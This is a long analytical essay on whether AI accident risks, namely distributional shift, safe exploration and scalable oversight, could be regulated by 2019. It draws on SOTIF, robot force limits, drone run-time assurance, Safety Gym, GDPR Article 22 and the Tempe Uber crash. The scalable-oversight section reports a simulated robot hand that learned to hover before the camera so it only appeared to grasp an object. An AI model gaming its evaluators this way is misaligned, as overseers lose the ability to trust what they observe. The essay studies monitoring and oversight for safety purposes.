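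Even 275 million miles is a lower bound, since it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%. They concluded that test driving alone could not show before sale that the cars were safe with respect to deaths and injuries. However, if the cars performed perfectly, a few million miles would be enough to compare their rates of injuries and crashes with those of human drivers. A regulator who relies on test driving therefore has to choose an event that happens often enough to measure and hope that it is a good proxy for deaths.

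### What happens when the conditions change

The stopping rule works only if later driving resembles the test driving. Safety engineers noticed this as soon as the RAND report came out. Peter Bishop calculated on a mailing list that a million miles would be enough to show that a driverless car crashed no more often than a human driver. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that this held only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers faced.

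As a second example, suppose a car brakes falsely once per million km on clear roads and once per 100,000 km in snow. If 5% of the test distance is in snow, the car averages one false braking per 690,000 km, which is within the limit of one per 500,000 km. If the manufacturer then sells the same car in a country where 20% of driving is in snow, it averages one per 357,000 km and exceeds the limit.

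The manufacturer can correct for this particular shift by giving the snowy kilometres more weight, if it knows both the rate in snow and how much it snows in the new country. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the general form of this correction. Each training example with input $x$ and correct answer $y$ receives the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, the input's probability in use divided by its probability in training. This method assumes covariate shift, $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$, which means that inputs may become more or less common but the right answer for a given input stays the same.

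Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable. To test it, an engineer would need correct answers for the new conditions, but usually has few or none at that point. In the braking example, the same radar echo might nearly always come from a manhole cover in the test country but from a low trailer elsewhere, and reweighting would not reveal the difference. The weights also become extremely unreliable when the two distributions are far apart, and if the test contained no snow, there is no snow data to reweight.

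Driving more kilometres would therefore not resolve the objection. A longer test on the same roads measures performance on those roads more precisely, but it provides no information about the conditions the test left out, which are the conditions that make up distributional shift.

### Three ways to reduce the problem

The most obvious response is to vary the test conditions. Annex D lists many suggestions: dusk and dawn, tunnels, metal bridges that can trigger radar braking, poorly marked roads, the lights of Las Vegas at night, and traffic in Naples, Bangkok and rush-hour Seoul. Drivers' habits vary too, so testers might tell drivers that they are evaluating the car's sound system, so that they drive as they normally would. Amodei and colleagues offer some support for variety, reporting that one of them had found that a speech recognition model trained on several different distributions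 also worked well on new ones. They add that engineers should stress-test such a model with distributions substantially different from any in training. Varying the conditions reduces the number of surprises, but no one can show that the list of conditions is complete.

A firm can also restrict the domain in which a system operates. The braking system in Annex B works only between 5 and 80 km/h, so the firm does not have to validate it on a fast motorway. Such restrictions suit regulators because an inspector can test them, for example by driving at 90 km/h and seeing whether the function is off. A limit based on "light snow" is harder to test because it is harder to measure than speed. Many shifts also occur inside the domain, for example when a new type of vehicle appears on the same roads at the same speeds.

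The third reply is a run-time monitor, which checks the inputs while the car is driving and triggers a warning, a reduced mode or a handover when they seem unfamiliar. ISO includes this among its measures, but describes it as recognising a *known* unsupported condition. A fog detector, for example, handles area 2, but a monitor for area 3 would have to recognise conditions that its designers never considered.

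Even with a good monitor, the car needs a way to respond to unfamiliar inputs. Amodei and colleagues suggest asking a person, but point out that there may be no time. They also mention methods for switching to cautious behaviour, but knew of nobody who had combined these with the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The problem is easier for the level 1 and 2 products ISO had in mind than for a driverless car, because the driver is already supposed to be watching and can take over.

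### Which software methods still apply?

An inspector who cannot rely on road testing alone might find more evidence in the software. Two studies from the University of Waterloo examined which software methods in ISO 26262 fit machine learning.

Salay and colleagues sorted the 34 techniques that concern individual software units into those that apply directly, those that need adaptation and those that do not apply. About 40% of these 34 techniques, not of all 75, do not apply. Most of those that carry over treat the software as a black box, as when engineers test it at the boundaries of the permitted input values. Some techniques that examine its internals also work. For example, engineers can break connections in a neural network or change its weights at random and observe the effect. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, would need adapting because people cannot read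 a trained network in this way.

A count of applicable techniques is not very informative by itself, because some techniques matter more than others. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* also shows that the highly recommended techniques that apply directly are mostly those for the lower integrity levels, where less is at stake.

The follow-up study, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, counts 83 methods and gives more weight to those the standard recommends more strongly. It considers two obstacles separately. When engineers have no specification but can interpret the software, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain usable. When they have a specification but cannot interpret the software, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods do. Both obstacles apply to a pedestrian detector based on a neural network.

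SOTIF did not fill this gap. Salay and Czarnecki wrote the follow-up while the specification was still in development. They observed that it dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests, but set no requirements for software development. Annex G of the published version adds some advice on training, but no requirements. Salay and Czarnecki also considered the gradual drift of operating conditions away from the training data to be unsolved in general.

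Salay and colleagues proposed several additions that an inspector could check. A standard could require a written specification for the training set, with measures of how well the data covers it. It could require two pedestrian detectors based on different models and training sets, so that a disagreement between them signals a possible error. A conventional program could also restrict the learned component to actions known to be safe. These measures limit the damage when a shift occurs, without requiring engineers to predict it.

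### Research metrics in 2019

Researchers had developed metrics for distributional shift by 2019, and a regulator might have considered using them. The best known came from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. They tested image classifiers on a standard collection of photographs altered by 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and snow, at five levels of severity. They scored each classifier's errors relative to those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, whose score they set at 100, with lower scores being better. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Claudio Michaelis and colleagues applied the same corruptions to pictures for object detection, including street scenes. The performance of standard detectors fell to 30–60% of its original level.

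This type of benchmark meets several of a regulator's needs because it is cheap, produces a numerical score, and gives the same result when two laboratories test the same model on the same pictures. But artificial snow on a photograph differs from snow on a road, and nobody had established how scores relate to the number of accidents.

Scores later improved from about 77 for ResNet-50, a common network in 2019, to about 28 for Meta's DINOv2 in 2023. Newer models learn from huge sets of web pictures, which presumably include plenty of blur, fog and snow, so a low score may show that these conditions are no longer new to the model. That would be good for safety in snow, but it would not show how the model handles the next unfamiliar condition.

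Other researchers tried to detect unfamiliar inputs directly (out-of-distribution detection). They usually measured success by the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. The result depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester chooses. A detector trained on street scenes may easily reject pictures of handwritten digits but still accept a street scene with an unusual vehicle. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that models' estimates of their own uncertainty, which are most needed when inputs differ from the training data, generally got worse as the shift increased.

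This was still unsettled six years later. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued that many popular detectors measure a classifier's uncertainty or how unusual its internal features are, which is different from measuring whether an input comes from a different distribution. For example, a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous picture, yet confident about one unlike its training data. A regulator who wrote one of the 2019 detection scores into law would therefore probably have required a score that measured the wrong thing.

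### Banks and medical software

US bank regulators had this problem too. Banks use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will repay, and such a model can fail when the economy changes. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They expected a bank to have people independent of the developers examine the reasoning behind each model, to monitor whether changes in customers or markets made the model unsuitable, and to compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

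That last comparison is the most useful for distributional shift because it uses data from the new conditions. Banks can do it because borrowers eventually repay or default, although this may take years. The guidance set no general limit on how wrong a model could be, so it was a process rule. But it had an advantage over most such rules because supervisors already examined banks regularly and could ask to see the comparisons.

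The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered a different case, medical software that continues to learn after approval. Its discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software as a Medical Device* (April 2019), proposed that manufacturers state in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will control them, including how they will collect new data, retrain the software and test the result. Manufacturers would also monitor the software's performance in real use. The FDA had invited comments on the framework, but it was still only a proposal at the end of 2019.

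Both approaches continue after release, where the 2019 edition of SOTIF stops. This would have helped greatly with cars, because 100,000 customers who each drive 15,000 km a year together cover 1.5 million km in about nine hours, in the actual conditions of use. A rule requiring manufacturers to count and report false brakings could have revealed the change in the snow example within days. It would have worked only after the cars were on the road, so it could supplement a test before sale but not replace one.

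### The verdict at the end of 2019

An outsider could recognise the failure in at least one class of products. When a car brakes hard on an empty road, anyone can see that something is wrong, even without knowing that an unfamiliar radar echo caused it. Missed detections are harder to recognise, because a system that overlooks a pedestrian leaves no trace unless the driver notices or there is a collision.

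False braking could also be measured by counting incidents per kilometre, and Annex B gives an explicit calculation relating that rate to collisions. Distributional shift itself had no such metric, since neither the corruption scores nor the detection scores had a known relationship to harm on the road.

A regulator could have used the national accident statistics and the simulation to justify a threshold for false braking. SOTIF sets no universal threshold, but its objectives require each firm to specify its own acceptance criteria and have evidence that it met its validation targets, so every compliant firm would already have had a numerical target. The regulator's choice would have been partly political, because it would have involved deciding how many additional rear-end collisions were acceptable in return for the crashes that emergency braking prevents.

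The test is the weakest point, although it was repeatable for known triggers, and one such test was already law in many countries. Since 2013, UN Regulation No. 131 on emergency braking in lorries and buses has required the vehicle to drive between two parked cars at about 50 km/h without triggering a warning or emergency braking. A regulator could have added manhole covers, metal bridges and drinks cans to the test.

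The long drive to find unknown triggers was not repeatable in the sense of the 1972 court decision on crash-test dummies. Suppose a car brakes falsely once per million km on average, half the rate the illustrative limit allows. It has only about a 22% chance of completing 1.5 million km without an incident, so two laboratories testing it would reach different verdicts about a third of the time, even in identical conditions. In practice, the roads and weather would also differ. To have a 90% chance of passing, the car would need to be about 28 times better than the limit. A longer test that tolerated a few incidents would give more consistent results but cost more.

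There was no difficulty about who must answer for the result. It is the manufacturer, which also chooses the training data.

Distributional shift could therefore be partly regulated before 2020, for emergency braking and similar assistance systems in cars. A regulator in 2019 could have written a performance rule for a list of known triggers. It could also have required each manufacturer to declare the operational design domain, set a maximum rate of false braking, drive the distance needed to test that rate and keep the logs. These duties would have required more than effort, because an inspector could compare the logs with the declared domain and check on a test track that the function switches off outside it.

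SOTIF gave regulators a firm basis for addressing distributional shifts that engineers could list, but a much weaker one for shifts they could not. This basis also depended on detailed accident statistics, an authority with test tracks, and a driver who could take over, which cars had and most other products lacked. A household cleaning robot in 2019 had none of these, so a regulator could have demanded at most that its manufacturer try to anticipate unfamiliar homes.

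## Limiting what a learning system may try

The manufacturer of a cleaning robot could let the robot learn from each home by trial and error instead of trying to anticipate every home. That might help with distributional shift, but some of the trials could do harm, which is the problem of safe exploration. A regulator could require the trials to stay within limits that people have set in advance. It could also require the system itself to judge which trials are too risky, but that is much harder to check.

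### Why trials are dangerous outside a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score called the reward, and learns to repeat what scored well. It has to try some actions that do not look best at the time, or it would never find better ones. A common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$. A robot that makes ten decisions a second with $\epsilon = 0.05$ does something random every two seconds on average. Another method, R-max, treats every action as promising until the system has tried it, so a cleaning robot using R-max would treat putting a wet mop in an electrical socket as promising.

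The worst a learning system can do in a video game is lose, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a real robot can destroy itself or get into a state it cannot leave. They also suspect that sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random actions, because the system consistently follows a bad plan. For example, a random twitch of the steering wheel lasts a fraction of a second, but a car trying out the wrong side of the road might stay there for a minute.

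Most developers therefore train in a simulator. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019), from OpenAI, predicts that this will change because some things are hard to simulate, such as how people react to a machine. It adds that a robot should never injure anyone while exploring.

Projects that do train on real machines often use hard-coded safeguards like the helicopter's. These work when the possible failures are few and known, and engineers still rely on them. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robots that learn on real hardware within purely rule-based geometric limits. Hard-coded limits also suit regulators because they are written down and an inspector can test them.

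### Force limits for robots that work beside people

Factories traditionally kept people out of a robot's reach while it was running. ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), is a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The robot can keep its distance by monitoring speed and separation, or limit its power and force so that contact does not injure anyone.

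DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, lists the limits that ISO adopted for contact. These are some of the values for clamping, when the robot traps part of the body:

| Part of the body | Maximum force | Maximum pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
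| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

The 65-newton limit for the face is about the weight of 6.6 kg. The limits double for a brief bump in free space, except on the face and skull.

The pressure limits come from an experiment in which 100 people reported when pressure became painful. The limits correspond to the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain by that point. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. A regulator could defend both sets of numbers, although ISO put them in an informative annex and expected them to change. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also examined the evidence for the draft limits, and the methods for testing them, in *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*.

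To test a robot, the inspector fixes a measuring device in its path. A spring in the device imitates a body part, with a stiffness of 75 N/mm for a hand and 25 N/mm for a chest. The robot moves into the device, which records the force and pressure. The robot fails if either exceeds its limit.

Two of DGUV's rules are particularly useful for a robot that learns. The tester must ignore any restriction on force or speed that is not a designated safety function, so gentle movement that the robot has learned does not count. The guide also calls for new measurements after a change of program. Because a learning robot's program changes constantly, the practical solution is to measure the robot at the highest force and speed that its safety controller permits. The result then covers anything the learned program may do along the tested paths.

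Somebody can also be held responsible. Under the European machinery directive, the company that assembles the robot system must assess the risks, declare conformity and put its name on the machine. The employer must then have the system inspected, normally every year.

These limits do not cover every way a robot can hurt someone. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asks whether a force-limited robot is acceptable when it handles a knife. A force limit alone might allow this, but the pressure limit would probably rule it out, because a blade concentrates force on a small area. Neither limit covers a robot dropping a pan of hot oil. ISO's specification also applies only to industrial robots.

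### A trusted fallback in the air

A drone cannot rely on soft contact for safety, so aviation engineers limit how it may fly. ASTM, an American standards organisation, calls this approach run-time assurance. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269-17, 2017) is for aircraft with software too complex to verify by the usual methods.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe the design in the revised standard they were helping to prepare. The complex software, which may be a neural network, normally flies the aircraft. A separate safety monitor continuously checks the aircraft's behaviour. If the behaviour crosses a set threshold, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function, which brings the aircraft back to a safe state. The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex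 software would otherwise have needed.

The threshold has to leave enough room to recover. Suppose a drone is descending at 10 metres per second and its recovery function can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop, plus 2 metres if switching to that function takes a fifth of a second. If it must never go below 20 metres, the monitor has to act at 32 metres or higher. Amodei and colleagues had suggested the same principle for exploration when they proposed that an aircraft may dive as long as a trusted program can still pull it out in time.

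Developers must also check that, for every speed, height or other condition in which the complex software may operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can deal with it. If either is missing, they must add it or prohibit flight in that condition.

An inspector can test this fence without understanding the neural network by replacing the network's output with a command to dive and measuring the lowest height the drone reaches. The inspector can also count the recoveries, since ASTM says repeated recoveries in one mission may indicate that the complex software is not working properly. F3269-17 gives the applicant a way to present evidence to an aviation authority, but it does not set a minimum height or a maximum number of recoveries for all aircraft. The standard also depends on having a safe action to fall back on. A drone can usually climb or land, but a surgical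 robot in the middle of an incision may have no equally safe option.

### Permits for road tests

Automated cars on public roads usually did not learn while driving. Engineers collected recordings, retrained the software and released a new version, so the trial and error happened across the whole project.

*Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) contains the rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted for these tests in 2019. A manufacturer needed a permit and proof that it could pay $5 million in damages. It had to test the cars first in controlled conditions that resembled each operational design domain as closely as practicable. A trained driver had to sit behind the wheel, ready to take over, unless the manufacturer had a separate permit for driverless tests. The manufacturer had 10 days to report any collision that caused injury or damage. Every year, it also had to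 report disengagements, which are occasions when the technology failed or the driver had to take over for safety.

An inspector could check compliance with all of these duties, and the department could suspend a permit immediately if safety required it. For driverless tests, the manufacturer had to declare the operational design domain and could lose its permit for testing outside it. It also had to submit a revised application before using a new type of road, entering a new area or raising the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. The manufacturer could replace the learned model without a revised application, because retrained software was not on that list.

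The rules set no maximum number of collisions or disengagements. A limit on disengagements would have penalised firms whose drivers took over early. Instead, the department decided whether a manufacturer's conduct was an "unreasonable risk", which is the kind of judgement that the 1972 court excluded from federal vehicle standards. Having a test driver did not guarantee safety, since there was one in the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

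California later required light vehicles to complete 50,000 miles at each phase of testing before moving to the next, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the stopping rule in SOTIF, 50,000 miles without an incident would show with 95% confidence only that incidents happen less than once in about 16,700 miles. The requirement is better understood as a way of taking on risk in stages than as proof of safety.

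### Clinical trials as a model

Medicine has the most developed rules for staged trials on people. A new drug typically goes to a few dozen volunteers, then to a few hundred patients, and then to several hundred or several thousand. In the United States, the FDA can stop a trial, and the sponsor must report within seven days any unexpected death that the drug may have caused.

Many trials also have numerical stopping rules. In the "3+3" design, common in early cancer trials, doctors give three patients the same dose. If none has a serious toxic reaction, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the doctors go higher only if none of those three has a serious reaction. Otherwise they stop raising the dose. An inspector can easily check whether the doctors followed this rule, but following it can still lead to the wrong decision. If a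 dose causes serious toxic reactions in half the people who take it, there is a 17% chance that the doctors will go on to a higher one.

A regulator in 2019 could have adapted staged drug trials to household robots. The manufacturer might start with a few robots in empty rooms, continue with trained staff present, and move to ordinary homes only if the robots had stayed below a fixed number of violations at each stage. Unlike a drug, a learning robot changes during the trial, so a good record from the empty rooms belongs to an earlier version of the program. The trial would therefore work best if the limits on what the robot may try stayed the same while the program changed.

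### Freezing the model before release

The simplest limit is to prohibit learning after sale. The developer trains the system, tests it and then freezes it, as in the off-line training that SOTIF's Annex G describes. An inspector can check that the installed model matches the tested one by comparing their digital fingerprints. Most of the machine-learning medical software that the FDA had cleared by April 2019 was frozen in this way, which is why the agency proposed a separate framework for software that changes in its discussion paper.

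Such a ban partly avoids the problem of safe exploration instead of regulating it. A frozen robot cannot adapt to an unfamiliar home, so the customer loses the benefit of learning in use and is more exposed to distributional shift. The dangerous trials may also just move to the developer's premises or to public roads. If the developer then sends out a new version every week, its customers are still taking part in a trial. A program with fixed parameters can also still experiment by trying one action after another until something works.

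But compliance with a ban can still be checked, and a ban makes sense where nobody can build a better safeguard. Aviation shows that a ban is not always necessary, because designers can let a system learn and restrict the consequences. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft, flown in various forms over two decades, whose neural network learned in flight how the real aircraft differed from its designers' model. A human safety pilot served as the fallback. The revised standard also includes an example from a specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which an autopilot continues to learn while run-time assurance blocks unsafe manoeuvres.

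### Reward with a cost limit

Researchers had also developed a way to put a limit into the learning process itself. In constrained reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward $r_t$ and a separate cost $c_t$ at each step $t$. The cost might be 1 whenever the robot touches something fragile and 0 otherwise. The system looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

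It should collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost at or below the limit $d$.

The usual alternative is to subtract a fixed fine from the reward for each accident. OpenAI, quoted in VentureBeat (2019), explains that a self-driving taxi may still collide often if each trip pays well enough. Suppose careful driving completes two trips an hour with one collision every 100 hours, while reckless driving completes three trips an hour with one collision every two hours. If a trip pays $10 and the fine is $25, careful driving earns $19.75 an hour and reckless driving earns $17.50. If the fare rises to $20 and the fine stays the same, careful driving earns $39.75 and reckless driving earns $47.50, so the taxi becomes reckless.

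With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, $d$, and the algorithm raises the fine when the taxi's collision rate is above $d$ and lowers it when the rate is below. This resembles a performance rule, because a regulator could set $d$ and leave the rest to the firm.

However, the system may take as much risk as the limit allows. If the limit is one collision per ten hours, the most profitable taxi in this example drives recklessly about 18% of the time. The limit also applies to the average, so the system can meet it despite a rare disaster if enough trips are uneventful.

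### What Safety Gym measured

On 21 November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments for comparing such methods. Its stated purpose is to measure progress towards systems that respect safety constraints while they train.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots, called Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box in a cluttered space. Each combination of robot and task comes in two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 environments. The clutter includes hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving objects, and Safety Gym records a safety violation when a robot enters or touches something it should avoid.

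OpenAI set the cost limit at 25 for each run of 1,000 steps. Standard algorithms, which ignored the costs, earned high rewards but far exceeded the limit. Versions with an adjustable penalty for costs mostly came close to the limit but earned less. Constrained Policy Optimization is designed to stay near the limit at every update but often failed to. Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning* adds that existing methods easily solved the simplest environments but failed in the hardest.

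A limit of 25 violations per run, on average, may be reasonable for research, but it would be strange as a safety rule. The smaller robots trained for 10 million steps, so a robot that stayed exactly at the limit would commit 250,000 violations. The average would also allow 1,000 violations in one run out of forty and none in the others. The robots began with no knowledge of the hazards and learned about them by running into them. Safety Gym therefore measured how well a system reduces its accidents, not how well it foresees them. OpenAI's stated aim was more ambitious, a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

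### Later work on real robots

Researchers have since come closer to keeping systems safe throughout learning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm for a robot that lacks an exact model of its own movements. The algorithm draws a finite number of plausible models and accepts only behaviour that satisfies the safety constraint in all of them. They prove that it stays safe with high probability under certain mathematical conditions, and they tested it in simulation and on real hardware.

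*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that constrained methods generally still do not guarantee safety during learning. Its method keeps violations within a bound with high probability if the initial policy is safe. If the initial policy is unsafe, violations decrease towards that bound. The researchers trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, then ran the finished policies on the machines. The hardware tests therefore provide little evidence about the safety of learning on a real robot.

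These guarantees would be useful to a developer but harder for a regulator to use, because an inspector with only the finished product cannot easily tell whether the mathematical conditions hold. People also still have to supply the constraint, and so say what counts as harm.

### The verdict at the end of 2019

The two possible requirements give very different answers to the five questions.

| Question | Trials stay within a fence | The system judges which trials are risky |
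|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider recognise the failure? | Yes, the machine exceeds a limit | Often not, because a reckless trial may end well |
| Is there a metric? | Force, pressure, height, speed or area | Only costs in research benchmarks |
| Is there a defensible threshold? | Yes for contact with workers, otherwise case by case | No |
| Is there a repeatable test? | Yes, with the machine at its permitted maximum | Only for dangers the tester already knows |
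| Is there a responsible party? | Yes | Yes |

A regulator could already have imposed the fence requirement on industrial robots that work beside people, at least for harm from contact. It could have made ISO's limits binding, specified which contacts to measure, and required testing at the greatest force and speed the safety controller allows. This is a firmer basis than SOTIF offered for distributional shift, because a force limit protects a worker's hand even if nobody foresaw why the robot would hit it, while a SOTIF test covers only the triggers on a list.

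A requirement to keep a learning system within set limits was partly ready for drones and road tests. Inspectors could have checked the limits a firm declared, but there was no general threshold for an acceptable number of recoveries or collisions. For household robots, the requirement was also partly ready at best. A regulator could have borrowed the force limits for industrial robots, but those were meant for workers, and homes also contain small children and hazards such as hot oil.

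A regulator in 2019 could have asked manufacturers to work on systems that judge for themselves what is safe to try, but could not have checked whether they had succeeded. An examiner would need to test the system on dangers that it had never met but could reasonably foresee. Amodei and colleagues warned that systems could overfit to the particular catastrophes in existing environments, such as Mars rover simulations, and proposed a much broader set of environments with many kinds of danger. If that set were public, however, firms could train for it as they can for any benchmark. The examiner would also have to measure how much the system learned, because a robot that refused to try anything new would otherwise get a perfect score.

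## Requiring human supervision and checking that it works

A developer who does not trust a learning system to judge its own actions can have a person check them. By 2019, several rules required people to supervise automated systems. An inspector could easily see whether a supervisor was present, but it was harder to show that the supervisor would catch the system's mistakes. Showing this was even harder in cases of scalable oversight, the accident problem in which a proper check takes too long to do often.

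### Oversight during training

Scalable oversight concerns how a system learns. Suppose a cleaning robot practises by cleaning an office 100,000 times, and a thorough inspection takes two hours. Inspecting every result would take about 100 people a year. A developer with one inspector can check 1% of the results in that year, and has to train the robot on the rest using a proxy that is quicker to check, such as visible dirt.

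Amodei and colleagues capture this difficulty in a research task called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The system sees its true reward in only a small fraction of its attempts, but researchers score it on all of them. Ideally, it learns which easily obtained signals predict the true reward and when they stop being reliable. Amodei and colleagues suggest starting with simple control problems, such as balancing a pole, and showing the reward in a random 10% of attempts.

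A regulator could not have turned this research task into a test for products, because scoring it requires the true reward for every attempt. A video game provides that reward automatically, but nobody has it for an office robot. If it were available, the developer could have used it to train the robot.

Paul Christiano and colleagues made human judgement go further in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watched two clips of a system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A separate model learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a total reward, $R_1$ or $R_2$. It put the probability that the person would prefer the first clip at

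$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If the first clip's reward is higher by 1, for example, the person has a 73% chance of choosing it under the model. The system then trained on the predicted rewards while the person compared new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

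Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots. However, a person's impression of a clip is also a proxy. OpenAI reported that one simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The method reduced the number of judgements a developer needed but did not show that those judgements were right.

### Rules for supervising a finished system

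The rules that existed before 2020 mostly dealt with human supervision of finished systems in use. Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan could be such a decision. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has at least the right to demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

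The EU's 1995 data protection directive contained an earlier version of the rule. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a book chapter comparing the two, finds that Article 22 offers stronger protection on its face.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a bank could pay someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities tried to close it in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). According to *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, a summary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

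An inspector can check a reviewer's authority by reading the job description and can check competence, to some extent, by looking at training records. The inspector can also look at the workload. A reviewer who handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is probably too little for a difficult case. But the guidelines set no minimum time per case and no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. Years later, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) observed that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a report on common but flawed assumptions about human oversight, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

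In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The first of their seven requirements is human agency and oversight. Under the guidelines, a person may be able to intervene in every decision, monitor the system as it operates, or decide whether and how to use it. The guidelines state that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and call for more testing and stricter governance where people have less control. An accompanying checklist for developers includes questions such as whether they have provided a stop button or a procedure for aborting an operation safely. An inspector can test a stop button, but the checklist provides no way to tell whether anyone would press it in time. The EU later included human oversight in its AI Act.

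### Hands on the steering wheel

The car industry had gone further, because it had long known that drivers stop paying attention when a car does part of the driving. ISO's SOTIF specification treats this as foreseeable misuse. One of its worked examples is a lane-keeping system that uses a camera to detect the lane markings and steers the car back when it drifts towards the edge. A driver on a motorway might come to rely on the system and let go of the wheel. If the system then steers wrongly, perhaps because of crossing lane markings before a construction zone, the driver may be unable to take over in time.

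In the example, engineers therefore add a capacitive sensor, which detects the driver's hands on the wheel by their electrical effect, and a warning for drivers who let go. They test the sensor on a rig and observe test subjects, for example in a driving simulator. Finally, they send the car on an endurance run to look for situations they had not considered. The sensor wrongly detects hands on the wheel only if somebody has deliberately altered the wheel, which ISO classes as abuse and excludes from the specification.

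ISO gives no figures for how long a driver may let go of the wheel or how many test subjects must succeed in taking over. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, however, already had a legal limit on hands-off time, which a laboratory can test with a stopwatch. Under UN Regulation No. 79, a lane-keeping system must show a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and add a sound after at most 30. If the driver still does not respond, the system must switch itself off.

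A sensor that detects hands on the wheel measures attention only indirectly, since a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone. It shows that the driver is in a position to take over, but not that they would notice when they need to.

### The crash in Tempe

A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, showed that a supervisor's presence can do little to keep people safe. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

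The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the system never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as she was. The system first classified her as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and later classified her as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

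The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking hard for a false alarm. During that second, the car travelled about 60 feet while the system checked the hazard. The operator was supposed to take over in that time, but the system did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because full braking could no longer prevent the collision and Uber had not allowed the system to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. Amodei and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a system that relies on human oversight needs something safe to do while it waits.

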